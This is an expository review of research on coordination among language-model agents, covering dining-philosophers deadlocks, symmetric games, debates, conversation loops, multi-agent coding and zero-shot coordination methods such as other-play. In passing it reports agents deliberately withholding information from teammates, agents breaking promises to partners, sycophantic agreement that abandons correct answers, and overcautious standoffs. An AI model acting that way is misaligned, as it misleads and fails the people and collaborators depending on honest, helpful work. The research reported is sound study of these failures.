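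Clashing conventions about yielding can be worse than no convention. Suppose that on narrow hill roads, drivers from one town let the uphill car go first, while drivers from another let the downhill car go first. When drivers from different towns meet, they always fail to coordinate. Both go if each is travelling in the direction that has priority in their own town, and both yield otherwise. With the doorway payoffs, their average joint payoff is −10, compared with 0.80 for selfish agents who randomise.

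Drivers who learn from experience may become too cautious when drivers from the two towns share the same roads. If each town's drivers make up between 20% and 80% of the traffic, more than a fifth of oncoming drivers will go, whichever way a driver is heading. Everyone's best response is then to yield, so every encounter becomes a standoff.

Drivers could avoid this if they knew which town the other came from. In the model in *Competing Conventions with Costly Acquisition of Information*, two groups prefer different actions, and an agent can pay to find out which group its partner belongs to. If the cost is too high, no agent pays it in the long run. On the hill road, number plates could show each driver's town for free, but the drivers would still have to agree on which town's rule to follow.

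## Do language-model agents get stuck by deferring to each other?

Language-model agents often fail to coordinate, but deference explains only part of the problem. In the most visible deadlocks, each agent has taken something and won't release it, and advising the agents to wait helps end the deadlock. Deference is easier to find in conversation, where agents give up correct answers to agree with each other or keep exchanging thanks.

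Unlike agreeing on a name, sharing a scarce resource requires copies of the same model to behave differently.

### Five philosophers, four actions

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem, with forks instead of chopsticks. Five copies of one model play the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. It sees only its two forks and its own meal count. A philosopher who ends a step with both forks eats and puts them back. The prompt explains the rules and asks the group to avoid deadlock, eat as much as possible and share the meals fairly.

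An episode lasts up to 30 steps. It counts as a deadlock if any step ends with every fork taken and nobody holding two, or if time runs out before everyone has eaten enough. This definition is broader than true deadlock, because any philosopher could still put a fork down and let a neighbour eat.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 episodes for each model, and compared the models with a player that chose its actions at random.

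| Player | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when they act one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

When all the philosophers acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random choice did. Random players deadlock less because all five seldom reach for the fork on the same side, and they sometimes drop a fork for no reason, which frees a neighbour. But the samples are too small to rank most of the models. GPT-5.2's true deadlock rate could be anywhere from 11% to 47%, which overlaps the range for random choice. Gemini's range starts at 74%, so it clearly deadlocked more often than random choice.

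Most models did better when they acted one at a time. A philosopher in this test sees both forks before choosing, so the last one to act in the first round can tell that a neighbour already has one.

When Gemini's philosophers acted one at a time, their deadlock rate was 0%, but they averaged only 0.057 meals per step, which would be fewer than two meals for the whole table in a full episode. Claude's averaged 0.078, despite their many deadlocks. It is hard to see how everyone in Gemini's group could have eaten enough, so the turn-by-turn deadlock rates should be read with some caution.

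### Grabbing or waiting?

Claude's turn-by-turn failures look most like excessive deference. In its deadlocked episodes, about 36% of the actions were waits, compared with 11% in Gemini's successful episodes. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that Claude tends to wait by default and think a prompt discouraging this would probably help.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets failed episodes against successful ones, and a philosopher who is already stuck can do little except wait. Claude's philosophers also spent many turns trying and failing to pick up forks, and none of them released one. Waiting was the problem if a philosopher holding one fork could have taken a free second fork and eaten. But if every useful fork was already held, only releasing one would have helped. Claude's failures probably come from both waiting too much and not releasing forks.

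Gemini's failures are easier to diagnose, because two of Hasan and BusiReddyGari's prompts encouraged its philosophers to wait. One told them to predict what their neighbours would do and to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once. The deadlock rate fell from 90% to 5%. The other told them to wait for a turn or two now and then instead of always grabbing immediately, and the rate fell to 0%. If Gemini's philosophers had been stuck because each was holding back, telling them to hold back more would not have freed them.

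All five philosophers received the same advice, but a language model's answers usually include some randomness, so they didn't all wait for the same turns.

### What else helped Gemini

The table gives the results for Gemini when all the philosophers acted at once.

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step for the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| No goal in the prompt | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
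| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait now and then | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

Five philosophers ate the most meals when those with even seat numbers took the right fork first and those with odd numbers took the left. Most neighbours then reached first for the fork they shared, and the one who missed it waited without holding a fork. This meant the philosophers could never all be holding one fork and waiting for another. However, this rule shared the meals less evenly than any other change in the table.

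One round of messages hardly helped. After a single exchange, each philosopher knows what the others planned but not how they will respond if the plans clash, so all five may change their plans in the same way. More rounds let them respond to each other's changes before anyone touches a fork. With three rounds, Gemini's philosophers did what they had announced 76% of the time. The extra messages required four to five times as many calls to the model.

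Remembering past steps didn't make a detectable difference, which fits the symmetry argument.

The effect of doubling the group from five to ten philosophers is harder to explain. If each philosopher independently reached for the same side 98% of the time, all five would do so in 90% of cases and all ten in 82%. The actual fall to 10% is much larger, so the bigger group must have changed how the philosophers behaved or how easily they recovered.

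Twenty episodes without a deadlock are compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested most of these changes only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all the models in the study date from 2025. The results are good evidence that a tie-breaker can prevent deadlock in a model that fails without one, but the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

### Copies that know they are copies

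Agents might coordinate better if they knew their partner thought as they did. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. The agents couldn't communicate, played each game once, and had instructions to maximise their own reward. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, ran on their developers' servers, and the other 11 were small open-weight models.

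The scores run from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 matches the worst Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. Many open models did fairly well when the copies had to make the same choice, but Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose differently.

The simplest game of this kind shows how bad that is. Two agents each choose A or B, and each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If both toss a coin, their choices differ half the time, which corresponds to a score of 0. A score of −0.5 means that their choices differ only a quarter of the time, as they would if each agent independently chose the same favourite option about 85% of the time.

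Knowing that its partner is a copy doesn't help an agent here, because it should expect the copy to make the same decision it does. Neither option is more polite than the other, so this failure comes from symmetry, not deference.

Battle of the Sexes does let a player give way, and Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in it. With the payoffs from the restaurant example, that score would mean the two clients met on only about 6% of evenings, because their assistants would nearly always both insist or both give way. We can't tell from the score which of these happened more often, although an instruction to maximise one's own reward makes insisting more likely.

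### Did the player numbers break the tie?

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when its copies had to choose differently from each other. In the simplest game, that means succeeding about 93% of the time. Two agents with the same information and separate random draws would differ at most half the time.

So something probably gave the copies different roles. Sinishaw and colleagues queried them as Player 1 and Player 2 and showed each the payoff table, so the most likely tie-breaker is a player's number or its place in the table. Both copies could then follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 takes the second". The researchers changed the order of the options between trials, but the rule would still work as long as both copies saw the same order.

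Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the agents had no player index to break the tie. That may explain why some open models failed, but it makes the two hosted models' high scores very hard to explain. It seems more likely that the stronger models found and used a cue, while the weaker ones didn't. Two driverless cars at a narrow gap have no label to break the tie unless someone supplies one.

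The open models also did poorly in larger groups. In one game, two teams with four to six agents between them had to avoid overloading a shared resource, and eight of the 11 models scored below the equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues left the hosted models out of the team games because of the cost.

### When similarity makes models yield

Telling a model that the other agent makes decisions similarly can make it more likely to yield. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had five models play Chicken and told them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, as a percentage between 0 and 100. They took ten samples for each decision. If both drivers swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10.

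Most of the models swerved about 90% of the time when similarity wasn't mentioned, which is the equilibrium rate for selfish players. Given almost any similarity score, most of them swerved every time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 swerved 70–90% of the time at scores below 80%.

In Chicken, this is a success, but the same reasoning would cause a standoff at the doorway. Suppose an agent reads a score of 50% as a 50% chance that its partner will make the same choice and a 50% chance that it will make the opposite one. With the usual doorway payoffs, going is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 3 = −3.5, and yielding is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Both agents therefore yield, and neither gets through. Kundu and colleagues didn't test such a game, so this is only a prediction about their models.

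With a score of 0%, Gemma 4 31B instead always drove straight, apparently on the assumption that a completely different driver would swerve. Two Gemma agents that both received this score would crash.

Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the players' stated reasons, and found that the players mostly reasoned about their own points and seldom about the total. The models therefore weren't necessarily yielding out of concern for each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude also responded to similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses. Some models may therefore yield to a stranger because of a number that carries no information about how the stranger will act.

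### Insisting and conceding

Most of these games are bare tables of numbers. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts similar choices into 1,535 high-stakes stories, such as two rival countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models recommended actions, and in the main results each model advised both sides.

In the 141 stories based on Battle of the Sexes, the two sides settled on the same option only 47% of the time, close to the 48% that selfish or fully considerate assistants achieve in the restaurant example. Agreement would be 47% if each side insisted on its own favourite 62% of the time, but also if each side conceded 62% of the time, so the figure alone isn't evidence of deference. GPT-5 Nano reached only 23% agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68%, which is more than independent random choices allow, so something in some of the stories must have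 led both sides to the same option.

The Chicken stories give clearer evidence about how models respond to someone who yields. Both sides cooperated in 77% of them. Cobben and colleagues then gave six models versions of the stories that added messages or contracts between the two sides. When models read that the other side would swerve, they often went straight. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

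Going straight is the best choice for a driver who is certain the other will swerve. But if both drivers are given that assurance, they will crash if both act on it. These models stopped being cautious once they predicted that the other side would be cautious. A habit of deference would have kept both drivers out of danger.

In an earlier study, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, GPT-4 also kept insisting on its own preferred option in repeated play. Such an agent would coordinate well with a deferential partner but badly with a copy of itself. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but its behaviour shows that a failure to coordinate doesn't prove that agents are deferring to each other.

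### Debates that end too soon

Deference has a more obvious effect when agents exchange opinions. Developers sometimes have several agents debate a question, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. But language models are prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with whoever they are talking to at the expense of the truth, and they do this with each other too.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) measured how often debating agents abandoned correct answers when they disagreed. Debates often collapsed into wrong answers, and the agents tended to echo each other without giving real arguments. Debates among three agents without a central judge collapsed less often than debates between two, and were more accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites an earlier finding that accuracy can fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones.

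Language-model agents that defer to each other in a debate seldom reach a standoff. If one agent answers 12 and the other 15, and they take turns revising their answers, the disagreement ends when one adopts the other's answer. The debate then finishes quickly, perhaps with the wrong answer.

Agents that revise at the same moment could keep swapping answers, as a fixed pair would in the naming game. If two agents disagree and each independently adopts the other's answer with probability *s*, they agree in the next round with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). That is 50% when *s* is ½ but only 18% when *s* is 90%, so very deferential agents would take longer to agree than moderately stubborn ones. Having agents debate in turn avoids this problem, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

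### Conversations that won't end

Two agents can also fall into a mild form of livelock in which they agree but keep talking. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a debate about school uniforms between Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini. The debate turned into a loop in which the models thanked each other for being thoughtful and added no evidence or objections.

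Courtesy seems to be the cause here. If both agents reply to every kind message with another one, neither will stop. Replacing one of them with a less polite agent that was willing to leave a compliment unanswered would end the exchange.

Some models point out the loop, but that doesn't always end it. In a conversation about New Year's resolutions, Claude Haiku wrote that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern", but the conversation drifted into remarks about the conversation itself.

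Evidence that such loops last indefinitely is weaker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents, Ash and Flux, that began relaying each other's messages at a user's request. Their exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It later turned out that a user had stepped in every few messages and made them write more. The case shows that a person can waste an agent's resources with little effort, but not that two agents will continue an exchange for days on their own.

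### Agents that won't help

Some groups of agents make little progress because their members aren't helpful enough. For *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game played by ten copies of one model. Each agent has tasks that require pieces of information held by others. Agents can ask for a piece, and the sender loses nothing by sharing it because it keeps a copy. Their instructions are to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

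To find out why groups fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all the requests, the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks. When the system answered every request, the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows tasks completed as a share of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
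|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models did very well once they no longer had to help each other, so they understood the task. Yadav and colleagues also examined the agents' private notes and found explicit decisions to withhold information. For o3-mini, the number of automatic requests may have been part of the problem, because it had answered 95% of requests in normal play.

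Agents in such a group sit idle with unfinished tasks because they are waiting for help that never comes. From outside, this looks like mutual deference, but deferring more to each other's requests would let them continue. A small payment for sharing improved the results of the models that had been withholding information.

### Two programmers on one codebase

Agents that write software together can fail in more ways. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent added a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested the result.

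Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent knew what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's changes wouldn't exist.
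- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for instance by leaving questions unanswered.

Mutual waiting isn't among these causes. In one example, an agent deferred to its partner by asking, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. Two courteous agents might have stopped there, but both carried on with assumptions that might not fit together, which is closer to a collision than to a deadlock.

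Deferential questions may still have made things a little worse. Pairs that avoided conflicting edits sent about two plans for every question, while pairs with conflicts sent 1.3. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of attempts ended in conflicting edits, compared with 52% when it didn't. Khatua and colleagues see questions mainly as a sign that a pair is already in trouble, so asking fewer of them might not help by itself.

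Messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. In the best negotiations, one agent proposed complete alternatives, each stating what both agents would do, and the other picked one. This still leaves a choice to the partner, but any option it picks settles what both will do.

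### How much of the failure is deference?

None of these experiments directly measures what share of deadlocks comes from agents deferring to each other. That would require a game in which agents achieve nothing if both yield, and a second run that replaces one of the stuck agents with a bolder one. The closest evidence comes from advising Gemini's philosophers to wait more often, which suggests that they got stuck by grabbing rather than by deferring.

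Deference therefore seems to be a minor cause of failure when agents share resources or work together. They more often fail because they make the same choice, withhold help or ignore what a partner has told them. Deference matters much more in conversation, where it usually leads to hasty agreement and only sometimes to an endless exchange.

This balance could change with newer models. The newest in these experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, coordinated well with their own copies, but they probably had player numbers or positions to go by. It is still unclear whether they would hold back without such cues. Models that reason carefully about being copies of each other have good reason to hold back, since each can work out that if it goes, the other will too.

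## Can courteous agents from different developers coordinate when they first meet?

Agents from different developers can coordinate at a first meeting if one choice stands out to both, or if their developers have agreed on a rule. Two courteous agents at a narrow gap often have neither. Researchers call the general problem of working together without earlier contact *zero-shot coordination*. They measure it with *cross-play*, which pairs agents produced by different people or training runs. *Self-play* pairs an agent with a copy of itself, so it can reward habits that no other agent shares.

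*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of two models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. To let an emergency vehicle through, the first pulls over to the right and the second to the left. Either habit works if everyone on the road shares it.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked which learning method independent developers should agree on if their agents will meet in situations nobody can foresee. One of their examples is driverless cars from several firms. They assume that developers can agree on a method but have no shared names for particular actions, so they can't agree in advance that every agent will pull "lever 3", for example.

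"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Another pair will probably settle on a different one, so agents from separate pairs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that both players can pick out without a label, and two players who choose it score 0.9.

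Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, finds the tenth lever automatically. During training, it keeps relabelling the game at random for one of the players, using only changes that leave the rules and rewards as they were. If an agent always pulls lever 3, its partner's "lever 3" may turn out to be any of the nine. No such relabelling can exchange the tenth lever with another, so an agent that pulls it always meets its partner there. In symbols, other-play looks for the strategies *π*₁ and *π*₂ that maximise

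the average of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)) over all relabellings *φ*

where *J* is the players' joint score.

The team tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to give hints. Ordinary self-play produced agents that scored 24.0 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.5 with other agents trained the same way. For example, one agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your second". Other-play raised the score between separately trained agents to 15.3. An extra training task, predicting whether each card was playable, raised it to 17.7 alone and to 22.1 when combined with other-play. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.8 with an other-play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent.

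Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these symmetries is computationally hard, and propose a method that doesn't require them. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead describes a way to learn a wider class of symmetries, including some that aren't simple relabellings.

### The tie that other-play leaves open

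Two agents that meet at a doorway can easily tell going from yielding, but they can't tell which of them should go first. The original version of other-play didn't cover this problem, because it relabelled actions and observations but never swapped the players.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to include such exchanges. An agent in the doorway game then has to allow for being in either role, so the pair get a joint payoff of 0.83, the same as agents with equal concern for each other.

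Treutlein and colleagues also found that other-play can rate several strategies as equally good even though players who use different ones fail to coordinate. In one of their games, two players each choose one of two levers, twice, and score when their choices match. If they match by chance the first time, repeating and switching are equally good as long as both players do the same. Goyal and Janssen found the same ambiguity in precedents. In the experiments, agents from separate training runs learned to repeat about as often as they learned to switch.

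A second game is more like the doorway. The players differ slightly because one has an extra task at the end. If their first choices don't match, the best strategies under other-play have exactly one player change levers, but either player could be the one to change. Treutlein and colleagues call the choice of player arbitrary and would prefer both players to choose at random again, although that would score lower on other-play's own measure.

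Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a function that gives every strategy a number, so that each developer can train several candidates and keep the one with the highest number. They prove that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues defined it, and it came close to the best possible scores in both games. But every developer has to use the same function, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the problem needs a stricter definition, in which developers may share general ideas but not code, settings or random seeds. They add that an arbitrary function could still work well if a central authority recommended it to everyone.

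### Nine games for language models

Language-model agents read about a game in words, so its labels have meanings that a partner may also recognise. Hayler and colleagues tested whether this helps agents coordinate. Their *text agents* read the state of the game and choose one action at a time, while their *code agents* write a program in advance that contains a strategy for both players. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that their partners would be made independently and asked them to aim for good cross-play.

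The table shows how often text agents failed badly when both players used the same model. Each figure comes from 50 or 100 games, and Hayler and colleagues set a failure threshold for each game.

| Game | What the players have to do | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Tell a partner which animal is behind a wall | 9% | 53% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game, so that a code can form | 16% | 4% |
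| The same with permuted signals | Do this without knowing which button shows which signal | 14% | 8% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Reveal a hidden card through a move, with one best code | 10% | 23% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same with two equally good codes | 20% | 21% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a weak bridge without staying on it together | 10% | 14% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Change places through a gap that fits one | 2% | 0% |
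| Matrix Game | Choose matching positions in a table with many good cells | 22% | 34% |
| Permuted Levers | Find the same lever within ten rounds, with different numbering | 2% | 2% |

The difference between self-play and cross-play is easier to see with code agents. Five models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) each wrote six programs per game. The next table shows average joint scores for three kinds of pairing. The best possible score is 10 in Cat and Dog, 10 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, and −5 in Narrow Tunnel.

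| Game | Both players from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

Programs written by one model can coordinate with each other but fail with programs written by other models. Gemini's Cat and Dog programs scored a perfect 10 with each other and −1.6 with other models' programs. A developer who tested only copies of one model would have missed the problem.

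Shared labels helped in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where nearly all the programs matched the moves and cards in alphabetical and numerical order. An agent that ignored labels would have taken a safe option worth 8. But alphabetical order depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English and *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Agents may also differ on whether to follow labels or payoffs. In another game, agents could meet at the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or at a lever marked with a big red arrow. Gemini always chose the lever with the highest reward, while Claude chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

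### Cat and Dog

In the game Cat and Dog, Alice sees which animal is on her side of a wall and moves first. Bob can see a light bulb but not the animal. Alice and Bob share all rewards.

- Alice can turn on the light or leave it off, at no cost.
- She can remove the wall, which costs 5 and lets Bob see the animal.
- She can end the game for a reward of 1.
- If the game continues, Bob guesses the animal, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stops for 0.5.

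If Alice and Bob share a code for the light, they get 10. If they don't, Bob guesses right half the time and they average 0. Removing the wall always gives −5 + 10 = 5. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *q* that Bob reads the light as she does. Signalling is then worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above ¾. Two strangers have no reason to be so confident, so the safe choice is to remove the wall.

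Many models used the light anyway and then found reasons for their choice. In one failed game, Gemini thought turning it on would usually mean "cat", while GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided it naturally meant "dog". Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

By default, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time as Alice. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and almost always turned on the light for both animals. Having a copy as its partner would have been a good reason to signal if GPT-5.2 had a consistent code. For two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, the rate of removing the wall when they saw a dog fell from over 95% to around 50%.

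Newer models aren't consistently better. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when it reasoned briefly but did so 74% of the time when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11% of cases, however long it reasoned.

### Narrow Tunnel, move by move

The tunnel has five tiles in a row, numbered 0 to 4, and only tile 2 is too narrow for both agents. Agent A starts on tile 0 and agent B on tile 4, and they have to change places. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move left, move right or stay. If both try to enter tile 2, neither moves. They also can't swap tiles if one of them is on tile 2.

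| Turn | A goes first | Both keep going | Both keep waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on 1, B on 3 | A on 1, B on 3 | A on 1, B on 3 |
| 2 | A on 2, B on 3 | The rules block both | A on 1, B on 3 |
| 3 | Both on 3 | The rules block both | A on 1, B on 3 |
| 4 | A on 4, B on 2 | The rules block both | A on 1, B on 3 |
| 5 | A on 4, B on 1 | The rules block both | A on 1, B on 3 |
| 6 | A on 4, B on 0 | The rules block both | A on 1, B on 3 |

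The score drops by 1 each turn until the last agent arrives, so the best possible score is −5. If both agents go or both wait, they waste only that turn, so each can safely toss a fair coin at the gap to decide whether to go. Exactly one agent goes on half of all turns, so they waste one turn on average and score −6 on average.

As text agents, Grok averaged −5.6 and GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9. Grok did slightly better than coin tossing, so it must sometimes have used a cue such as the direction of travel. GPT-5.2 nearly always got through but wasted about four turns.

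Code agents failed more often because they relied on fixed roles. In one of Claude's programs, the agent heading right waits, while in one of GPT-5.2's it goes first. Each program works perfectly when paired with itself, but the two fail together in either direction. If Claude's agent heads right, both wait, and if GPT-5.2's agent heads right, both try to enter the narrow tile and the rules block them.

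Even Claude's own programs could fail to coordinate with each other. Each scored −5 with its own other half, but when Hayler and colleagues paired programs that Claude had written separately, two of the three pairs got stuck for the whole game. The three pairs averaged −68.3, the mean of two scores of −100 and one of −5.

### Brittle Bridge, move by move

Both agents start on the same side of a five-tile bridge. They can share a tile, and each turn they simultaneously choose to step forward, step back or stay. The bridge holds both for one turn, but if both are still on it a turn later, it collapses, the game ends and they lose 1,000. On any turn without a collapse, they lose 1, as in the tunnel.

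The best plan needs a leader and a follower. The leader steps forward every turn, and the follower waits until the leader has reached the fourth tile. On turn 5, the leader steps onto the last tile and the follower onto the first, so both are on the bridge. On turn 6, the leader steps off, just in time. The follower arrives on turn 10, for a score of −9.

Without roles, the agents can deadlock, with both waiting at the bridge, or livelock, with both repeatedly stepping on and retreating at the same time. If both step on and keep going, the bridge collapses.

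Text agents failed in 10% of games with GPT-5.2 and 14% with Grok. GPT-5.2's failures were games that took too long. Its average score of −13.0 rules out any collapse, since even one in 50 games would have lowered the average by about 20. Grok averaged −149.7, which is about what seven collapses in 50 games would give. Some code agents couldn't cross even when paired with their own counterparts. DeepSeek wrote an elaborate rule that compared the agents' past moves, and its programs averaged −598 when paired with each other.

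### Shared instructions for every agent

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give all their agents the same short text, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*. In their handwritten version, they tell agents to avoid signals that could just as well have meant something else, and role assignments that could be reversed between symmetric players. They add that most actions rely on some convention, so an agent has to judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential.

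In Cat and Dog, the instructions worked extremely well for text agents. When four models from different developers played in every combination, all scored exactly 5 in every game. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games didn't achieve this. The instructions reduced Grok's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five.

The instructions also made agents too cautious. In the ten rounds of Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players could accept 5 points in one round in exchange for certainty, agree on a code, and then use it to score 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 95. With the instructions, both models chose certainty in every round and scored 50.

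| Game | Model | Score without instructions | Score with them | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 16% | 0% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.6 | −5.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow Tunnel | GPT-5.2 | −8.9 | −8.4 | 2% | 2% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |
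| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | −13.7 | 10% | 10% |

For code agents, the instructions clearly helped only in Cat and Dog and the game with the red arrow. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, they lowered cross-play between models from 9.5 to 7.1 because some programs stopped using the alphabetical code that had been working.

The team also had a language model evolve a definition by proposing changes and keeping those that improved cross-play. The evolved definition is about a third as long as the handwritten one and includes an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It worked better than the handwritten one when Grok played as a text agent, and it modestly improved cross-play between other models.

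### Does a ban on arbitrary roles leave both agents waiting?

"Left goes first" and "right goes first" are equally good rules for the tunnel, so a strict reading of the handwritten instructions forbids both. Two agents that follow the same instructions and make no random choices would then stay stuck. They can still toss a coin, which gives neither agent a role in advance.

Some of the code agents seem to have done this. Without the instructions, Gemini's tunnel programs scored −5.0 with each other and −17.0 with other models' programs. With them, the scores were −6.0 and −6.0. A fair coin gives almost exactly this result, and it does so with any partner. If one agent goes with probability ½ and its partner with probability *r*, exactly one of them goes with probability

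½(1 − *r*) + ½*r* = ½

whatever *r* is. So an agent that tosses a fair coin gets through just as quickly with a partner that always waits, one that always goes, or one that also tosses a coin. It gives up one turn on average, compared with a perfect agreement, and no longer needs the agreement. Claude's programs benefited much less. With the instructions, two of the three pairs it had written separately still scored like pairs that never got through.

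The text agents in the tunnel barely changed, so the ban didn't leave them stuck. The ban did lead to deadlock on the bridge, where Hayler and colleagues report that each agent waited for the other to step on first. Grok's failures rose from 7 games in 50 to 15. That rise could be partly chance, but the failures clearly changed from collapses to standoffs, because Grok's average score with the instructions was far too high for any collapses to have occurred.

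The results probably differ between the games because both agents going at once wastes one turn in the tunnel but may waste 1,000 on the bridge. An agent without a role can therefore safely try going in the tunnel, but has good reason to hold back on the bridge. Tossing a coin on the bridge is safe only if both agents retreat after stepping on together. GPT-5.2 wrote a bridge program with a random delay at the start and an emergency rule for when this happens.

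### Who gains from a pushier agent?

A developer doesn't have to wait for an agreement. It can make its own agent a little more assertive and let others give way. Suppose that everyone's agents go 10% of the time in the doorway game, where going first pays 3, going second pays 2 and a collision costs each agent 10. Two such agents get 0.35 each on average. If one developer switches to an agent that always goes, the results are:

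- for the assertive agent, 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7
- for its partner, 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8

When one developer makes its agent assertive, both agents do better than when both yielded, because one now goes first. But the assertive agent gets most of the gain, so the other developer has a reason to make its own agent assertive. If both developers do this, their agents collide every time they meet. Once more than 20% of the other agents go first, an agent does better by yielding, as in the hawk-dove game.

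A developer's share of the traffic matters too, because its agents also meet each other. Suppose that a company's agents make up a share *s* of the agents they meet, that they can't recognise each other, and that everyone else's agents always yield. If the company's agents go with probability *p*, each gets on average

*s*(5*p* − 15*p*²) + (1 − *s*) × 3*p*

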